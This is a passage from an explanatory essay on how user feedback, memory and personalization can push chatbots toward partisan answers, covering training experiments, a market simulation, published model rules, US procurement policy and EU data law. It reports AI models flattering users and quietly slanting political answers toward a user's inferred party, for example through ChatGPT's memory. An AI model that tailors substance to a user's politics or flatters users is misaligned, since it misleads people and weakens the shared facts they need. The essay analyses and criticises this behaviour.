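The 90/10 split is meant to make an effect easy to detect, not to imitate a real chatbot's audience. The simulated users also exaggerate partisanship, because each one prefers whichever available answer is most popular in their party. If 55% of Republicans favour one option and 45% another, every simulated Republican backs the first. Gentler training also led to less disagreement, with the copies differing on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

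The political shift was smaller than the number of changed answers suggests. Törnberg's team scored each answer by the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did. Based on their estimates of how strongly the models responded to the feedback, the copies' average scores differed by only about 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points under the stronger training. Many of the changes must have gone in the unexpected direction or been between options with similar support in both parties.

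But the effect can spread to new topics. When the researchers removed a policy area from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions about that area, depending on the prompt. In Mistral, a consistent political difference carried over mainly to economic and welfare questions, while in GPT-OSS the direction of the difference varied. So feedback about immigration could change what some models write about wages.

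User feedback can affect commercial chatbots. Free Systems recounts that after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, the company said it would rely less on short-term feedback. But that episode was about flattery, and companies disclose little about how they use feedback on political answers.

### The full loop exists only in a simulation

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly choose among four chatbots. Political positions run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the chatbots start close to the centre. After each round, a chatbot at position *z* moves as follows:

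new *z* = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

Here *f* is the average feedback from a chatbot's users, *η* is how strongly the chatbot responds to that feedback, and *λ* is the strength of the pull back toward the centre. In the main simulation, *η* is 0.05 and *λ* is 0.01. A 90/10 conservative audience has an average position of +0.32, which would move a chatbot from 0 to +0.016 in one round. If the audience stayed the same, the chatbot would settle at about +0.27. Raising *λ* to 0.05 would lower that to +0.16.

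In the simulation, a chatbot slightly to the right attracted more conservatives, whose feedback moved it further right, which attracted still more of them. The chatbots mostly kept their original left-right order while the distances between them grew. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each chatbot learned from a random mix of users, most of this growth disappeared.

Whether the loop makes the initial differences grow depends on how much users care about small political differences. The choice experiment can't settle this, because a 19.9-point gap could mean that people reacted strongly to slight differences or weakly to large ones. The main simulation assumes a reaction near the strong end of the plausible range. With other plausible values, the initial differences don't grow.

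Users in the main simulation also choose a chatbot based only on politics, with some randomness, ignoring price, quality and which chatbot came with their phone. Törnberg and colleagues present the simulation as a way to find the conditions for a spiral, not as a forecast.

### Pooling feedback across groups

A company could break the loop by training on feedback from a politically mixed population instead of only its own users. Törnberg's team tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by gradually replacing each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

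| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once. A separate run with the same settings and no pooling gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so chance can move these figures by at least five points. A difference of that size is too small to explain the fall to 3.8%, but it weakens another result, that disagreement rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9% as the number of simulated users per question went from 10 to 20 to 50.

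Pooling feedback is harder when users are divided between companies. If nearly all of a chatbot's users are conservative, pooling their feedback changes little. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies could share reference data or evaluation standards, but acknowledge that the companies have commercial reasons not to. Somebody would also have to decide whose preferences to include.

### One chatbot that adapts to both sides

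A company could instead keep both groups by having one chatbot tailor its answers to each user. To explore this, Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, stating the user's party in every example. The table compares how often these models changed their answers when the user's party changed with how often the separately trained copies disagreed.

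| Model | Two copies with partisan feedback disagreed | One model answered the two parties differently |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3–4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Varied with the prompt format |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 19–24% |

Mistral's copies diverged least, but the single Mistral model adapted most to the user's party. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. This hints that tailoring could replace divergence between models, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three models with one tailoring run each.

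If so, tailoring would give Ben less reason to leave for a conservative chatbot, and the company would keep getting feedback from both sides. But the division would then be inside one product and harder to see, because Ben can't easily check what ChatGPT tells Ana, while anyone can compare Grok with Claude.

Sorting and tailoring together can also separate answers more than either does alone. In the earlier toy model, with Ana at −1 and Ben at +1, a shared chatbot with a tailoring level of 0.25 produces a separation of 0.5. If Ana and Ben instead use separate, untailored chatbots with default answers at −0.4 and +0.4, the separation is 0.8, and it rises to 1.1 if both chatbots also tailor at 0.25. The skew is zero in both two-chatbot cases, so a market divided by politics could look balanced on average while Ana and Ben read very different answers.

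### Do people learn less from the other side's chatbot?

People who use different chatbots can still come away with the same facts. The two fact-checking chatbots that He and colleagues built both ran on GPT-5.1, but they searched different news outlets and had instructions to reflect opposing ideologies. In one experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, while in the other, people used only the one they chose. Everyone rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after the check. The table shows the average change.

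| Headline and verdict | Used both chatbots | Used their chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts on headlines moved people's trust in those headlines in the right direction, whether or not people shared the chatbot's politics. A political mismatch made no significant difference for false headlines. But when a true headline favoured the other side, trust in it rose less when people saw the chatbot as politically distant from them than when they saw it as fairly close.

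The chatbots differed slightly in accuracy. Across the two experiments, the left-wing chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-wing one 80% to 86%. For false headlines, the left-wing chatbot was correct 90% to 91% of the time, and the right-wing one 85% to 91%. Conservatives who chose the right-wing chatbot were therefore somewhat more likely to get a wrong or inconclusive verdict.

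Both chatbots also had instructions to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible, and He and colleagues credit these instructions for much of the chatbots' accuracy. A commercial partisan chatbot might have no such instructions, and people in these experiments tended to believe the chatbots even when their verdicts were wrong.

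## How should a chatbot handle political questions and what it knows of the asker?

When Ana and Ben ask a chatbot about the minimum wage, its developer has to decide how it should answer and whether its information about them should change the answer. The most defensible policy is probably to give both the same balanced account, use personal details only for style and examples, and argue for one side only when a user asks. OpenAI's written rules come close to this, although ChatGPT doesn't always follow them.

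### One question under six policies

Suppose Ana earns $12 an hour in a warehouse, Ben owns a shop with six employees, and both ask whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15.

| Policy | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral answer | The case for and against, what economists dispute, and no verdict | The same |
| Several reasonable views | Reasons for $15 everywhere, a lower rate in cheaper regions, wage subsidies, or no change | The same |
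| Mirroring the public | One position, picked at random in proportion to the polls | Another random pick, possibly the opposite |
| User steering | Balanced, unless she asks for a perspective | Balanced, unless he asks for one |
| Full personalization | Yes, because she seems to favour it | No, because he seems to oppose it |
| Personal examples only | The shared arguments, applied to her pay and hours | The shared arguments, applied to his payroll and staff turnover |

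### The same balanced answer for everyone

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for model behavior, makes balance the default. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the laws, norms and competing views without taking a stance. It should give each position's strongest arguments, with more space for positions that have wider acceptance and better evidence. OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy has a paragraph on revenue and fairness, another on investment and capital flight, and a closing sentence about weighing them.

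The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 sets a similar default. Anthropic wants people of all political views to rightly see Claude as fair. It also wants Claude to pass an "ideological Turing test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

The main argument for this policy is that a company with hundreds of millions of users shouldn't nudge them toward its own politics. OpenAI writes that the goal of an assistant is to assist humanity, not to shape it. Giving everyone the same answer also makes it easier to check, since Ana and Ben can compare what they read.

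Fisher and colleagues object that full neutrality is impossible, because somebody has to choose which views to include and which questions to treat as settled. For example, OpenAI's rules make an exception to neutrality for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should clearly call wrong. But many people on both sides of the abortion debate believe that a fundamental right is at stake, and OpenAI has to decide that abortion doesn't belong in that category.

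The political climate can also influence what a company calls neutral. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic rewards Claude for respecting "traditional values and institutions". The article interprets this as a response to current political demands in the United States.

Fisher and colleagues reply with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it, including presenting several reasonable views, being open about a stance, and having a variety of systems for people to choose from. This is a good reply, because an answer with three paragraphs for one side and a sentence for the other is less neutral than one that develops both, even if nobody can say exactly what a perfectly neutral answer would be.

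A more practical weakness is that both companies let businesses change the default, so it doesn't cover every product built on these models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model then replies to a user that it doesn't believe in the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, it sets a stricter rule that third-party customization must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

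### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could reflect a divided public. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the range of reasonable views in each answer. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as people in a given population do. A "steerably pluralistic" model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.

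The first kind has a clear advantage over a simple two-sided answer because many people don't fit either side. An economically liberal voter who wants secure borders may not find their view in a standard summary of Democratic and Republican positions on immigration.

Current models don't represent the range of people's views very well. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked about 1,200 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their views on 60 questions. They grouped participants by viewpoint and counted how many viewpoints each answer represented. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean the answers represented every viewpoint.

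Again, someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A list can also make a false claim look like one opinion among several. Developers can limit this by having the chatbot list positions on what the government should do and describe the evidence separately. The answer to Ana could present four wage policies, along with one summary of the evidence on what happened to jobs.

Giving answers in the same proportions as the public works better for simulating a survey than for answering a person. Ana and Ben would get different answers by chance, and neither would learn why the other disagrees. But a model that has information on how opinion divides can report it. It could tell both of them that American voters split almost evenly when asked to choose between a higher minimum wage and more entry-level jobs.

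Standard training seems to make this harder. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues tested three families of models and found that training after pretraining can make the models' answers match a real distribution less closely. It can also make the models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt, which is one way to steer them.

Steering leaves the choice with the user. Ben can ask for the free-market case against a $15 minimum wage, knowing he will get only one side. OpenAI's rules generally allow this, and its models should also argue against the user's view on request.

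However, many people will never ask for a particular political view, so chatbots still need a good default. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, but that defaults are powerful. A request for "the conservative view" may also produce an outsider's caricature, since models tend to understate the variety within the groups they imitate. A useful standard is Anthropic's ideological Turing test, under which conservatives should be able to recognise the answer as their own view.

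### Should a model learn each user's preferences?

One argument for more personalization is that averaging people's preferences can underrepresent minorities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring answers with caveats. Preference training can make a model favor direct answers by much more than 60 to 40.

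A reward model usually treats the chance that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* as a function of the difference in their scores:

P(*A* preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores of the two answers. If 60% of people prefer *A*, its score is higher by 0.405. If the language model was equally likely to write either answer before training, the odds that it writes *A* after fully optimised training are e^(0.405/*β*) to 1, where *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. At *β* = 1, the model writes *A* 60% of the time. At *β* = 0.1, it writes *A* 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who wanted caveats almost never get them.

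The paper argues that the "average user" may not exist. If people's preferences form separate clusters, an average can fall between them and suit nobody. The paper also mentions Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions all at once. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to preference training, but the theorem supports the general point that combining preferences always involves value choices.

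On this view, personalization lets people with minority preferences get better answers without making anyone else's worse. That works for style, since Ben can get the short answers he likes and Ana the long ones she likes without either affecting the other.

The argument is weaker for politics, because Ben's vote on the minimum wage affects Ana's pay, and her vote affects his business. If each reads only what suits them, they may also lack the shared facts they need to argue about the policy. The paper adds that satisfying people's current preferences too well can remove the friction that leads them to change their minds.

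The paper proposes "bounded personalization", in which models should adapt style, tone and technical level freely, adapt on value-laden topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control, and not adapt facts at all. It also suggests that models could learn what people think about personalization, since many don't want a filter bubble.

The paper argues that facts should stay the same for everyone because factual errors affect other people. Political persuasion also affects other people, through elections, so the same reasoning supports stricter limits on political tailoring than the paper proposes.

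In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose dividing control over personalization into three tiers. The law sets restrictions that nobody can switch off, the company adds its own restrictions and requirements, and users tailor what remains. This proposal leaves open whether a chatbot should adapt to a user's politics, but it means the user's preference alone isn't enough to justify doing so.

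### Tailoring the examples without changing the substance

One compromise is to tailor style and relevance while keeping the substance the same, but emphasis is difficult to place. The paper on personalized preferences treats emphasis, like style and tone, as something a model can safely adapt, but OpenAI lists selective emphasis among the ways a model could steer a user. OpenAI's view makes more sense in politics, since the Princeton researchers found that the slant in ChatGPT's answers about the midterms came mostly from what the answers emphasized.

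Suppose Ben pays his six employees $13 an hour for 30 hours a week. A $15 minimum wage would cost him 6 × 30 × 52 × $2, or $18,720 a year before payroll taxes. Ana, who also works 30 hours a week, would get a raise of $3 an hour, or 30 × 52 × $3 = $4,680 a year. Both figures are correct and relevant. But if the chatbot tells Ben only about the cost and Ana only about the raise, its answers slant in different directions even though no sentence in them is partisan.

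The chatbot can avoid this by explaining how both sides of the argument apply to each person. It would also tell Ben that higher pay may reduce staff turnover and that his local competitors would face the same rule. It would also tell Ana that her employer might cut her hours, and that she would earn less than now only if they fell below 24 a week (24 × $15 = 30 × $12). It would give both the same description of what economists think about a $15 minimum.

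Users often don't want a personalized answer. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans about 60 everyday questions. On average, people wanted personalization 48% of the time for subjective questions and 34% for objective ones. They wanted it more for advice (49%) than for information (35%). Users with political questions often ask for both information and advice, which is a reason to separate the facts from how they apply to the user's life.

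### Requests and stored guesses

OpenAI's rules treat what a user requests differently from what the chatbot infers. They rank instructions by authority, and the lowest level is called "guidelines". Context or a user's history can override guidelines without the user saying anything. The rules on objectivity and sycophancy are one level higher, so only an explicit instruction can override them. In ChatGPT, personalization should never override anything above the guideline level.

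If ChatGPT's memory contains a note that Ben is a conservative, it should still give him a balanced answer. If he says "I don't want to hear about both sides!", it can answer from his perspective instead. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model explains that balance is its default, agrees to use the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation, and offers to do the same in future conversations if asked.

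This preserves most of the appeal of steering while ruling out hidden accommodation. But Ben might make the request during an angry conversation in October, forget about it, and still get one-sided answers the following March. A developer could reduce that risk by making such requests expire, or by reminding him when one affects an answer.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the Princeton audit, memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly toward the user's party, which the rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

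Anthropic's constitution includes a more general warning sign of manipulation, which is influence that the person would be upset to learn about. Hidden political tailoring often seems likely to upset people in this way. Ben probably wouldn't mind learning that ChatGPT used his shop as an example, but he might well mind that it left out an argument because of how he votes.

### What the US government requires from suppliers

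Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

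A federal employee can therefore ask for a one-sided argument. The order is less clear about memory, because a political view someone mentioned last month may not count as prompting a slant in today's answer. The ban also covers only intentional judgments, whereas accommodation seems to be largely an unintended result of training, so a model could comply and still give liberal and conservative employees different answers.

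The order also isn't neutral about what counts as ideology. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, associates it with concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and gives no example from the political right. A supplier might therefore reasonably worry more about left-wing answers than right-wing ones.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explains how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which issued this memo as M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies must ask suppliers for four things:

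- a policy on acceptable use
- a document describing the model, the wider system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of political bias tests, if they think a particular use calls for it. So a supplier can meet the minimum without providing a dedicated test of political bias. The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

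Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that, under this arrangement, the companies with the most to gain evaluate their own models and can optimise them for popular tests. Agencies need to update existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading suppliers already had contracts when the memo came out. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. Users' complaints go mainly to the supplier, though the memo requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report problems.

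Some agencies can be stricter. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, includes a clause for new contracts that prohibits a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective". A guess about the user's views based on memory isn't an explicit request, so this clause covers hidden accommodation much better than the executive order does.

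The clause requires contractors to test for bias with government-approved test suites and to recheck compliance every year unless the government sets another schedule. If they don't fix a problem, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. This partly answers Hickok's criticism, but the contractor still runs the tests and gives the department a summary only on request.

### Political opinions under European data law

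Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. A note that Ana went to a union meeting, or that Ben wrote a speech for his church, could therefore be sensitive even if neither of them has discussed politics.

Explicit consent is the most relevant exception for a commercial chatbot. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but a private chat is unlikely to qualify. Needing the data to fulfill a contract with the user isn't enough, because Article 9 has no general exception for contracts.

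Inferences about a person's politics can be protected too. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. If a chatbot wrongly concludes from Ben's complaints about permits that he is a conservative, that guess could still be protected data.

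The GDPR also gives people the right to see, correct and delete data about them. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used the right to see their data to obtain their ChatGPT memories.

Consent may be a weak safeguard. In a field study, Wang and colleagues offered half of the ChatGPT users an extra 40 cents to share what the chatbot had stored about them, which made them twice as likely to do so. The researchers also argue that informed consent is harder with chatbots because they draw on whole conversations instead of a few pieces of data with a clear purpose. Someone who turns on memory to get better recipes may not realise that they are also agreeing to different answers about taxes.

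Data law also does little to regulate the answers themselves. A company could obtain valid consent and still give Ana and Ben opposing accounts of the minimum wage. Even if it stored nothing, its model could still adapt its answers to the loaded terms in a question.

### European regulators on voting advice

Shortly before the Netherlands voted in October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. It had given four chatbots the profiles of voters who fitted particular parties, and compared the chatbots' advice with that of established voting guides. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. One chatbot chose these two more than 80% of the time. The authority called on companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

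The main objection to chatbots' voting recommendations is that they are hard to check, not that they are personalized, since voting guides also match parties to a user's views. A traditional guide asks everyone the same questions and applies a fixed formula to parties' recorded positions, all of which outsiders can check. A chatbot's recommendation can change with the wording of the request, and nobody can easily trace how it was produced.

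The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. It is less clear how that applies to a general chatbot, which people mostly use for other things. A chatbot could reasonably help a voter list their priorities and look up each party's position, then send them to an official guide to see which party matches them best.

### What memory controls can and can't do

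The most direct safeguard is to keep political inferences out of memory. A chatbot could store "owns a shop", which helps with many tasks, but not "probably a conservative". It could ask before saving anything about politics, religion or union membership, and show which stored facts it used in an answer. Users should be able to correct or delete those facts and reset the whole profile, as the paper on personalized preferences recommends.

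These controls would have a limited effect, because a model can infer someone's politics from harmless-looking facts and from the wording of a question. Developers therefore also need to change how their models respond to political signals, and to test whether the change works.

### Testing with matched users

Anthropic uses paired prompts to compare a model's responses to opposing requests, such as essays for and against a policy. To measure whether a chatbot's answers change with what it knows of the user's politics, a tester needs to keep the request the same and change the user. The tester could set up accounts with histories that differ only in a few political details, ask the same question from each, and compare the answers without knowing which account produced them.

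Answers also vary by chance, so the tester needs enough of them to detect a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16/*d*² independent answers. That is 400 answers per group for a difference of 0.2, roughly what the Princeton audit implies for memory, and 16 per group for a difference of one standard deviation. A test with 20 answers per group could therefore catch blatant accommodation but would usually miss subtle accommodation.

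The tester should report the average slant, the difference between the groups, and each group's refusal rate. The conversations should last several turns. Anthropic notes that its 2025 test scored only one response to one short prompt and focused on American politics.

Developers can run such tests more easily than outsiders because they can see what memory adds to the input and switch each part on and off. But they also have a stake in the result. An agency or independent auditor could write the questions and keep them secret until the test, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them.

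### Asking for balance

Instructions to be balanced are easy to give and often help. Anthropic uses them in Claude's system prompt, and American readers saw less slant in models' answers when researchers told the models to be neutral. Telling a model to lean the other way is less useful, since models that Fu and colleagues gave a conservative persona still shifted toward the user.

Users can write their own instructions too. Ben could write, "Give the best argument on each side, separate disputed facts from value judgments, and don't take my politics into account." He could then ask what someone who disagrees with him would say the answer left out. This works only if he thinks to ask, so it can't replace a good default. On settled questions, asking for two equal sides may also lead the chatbot to give a false claim more space than it deserves.
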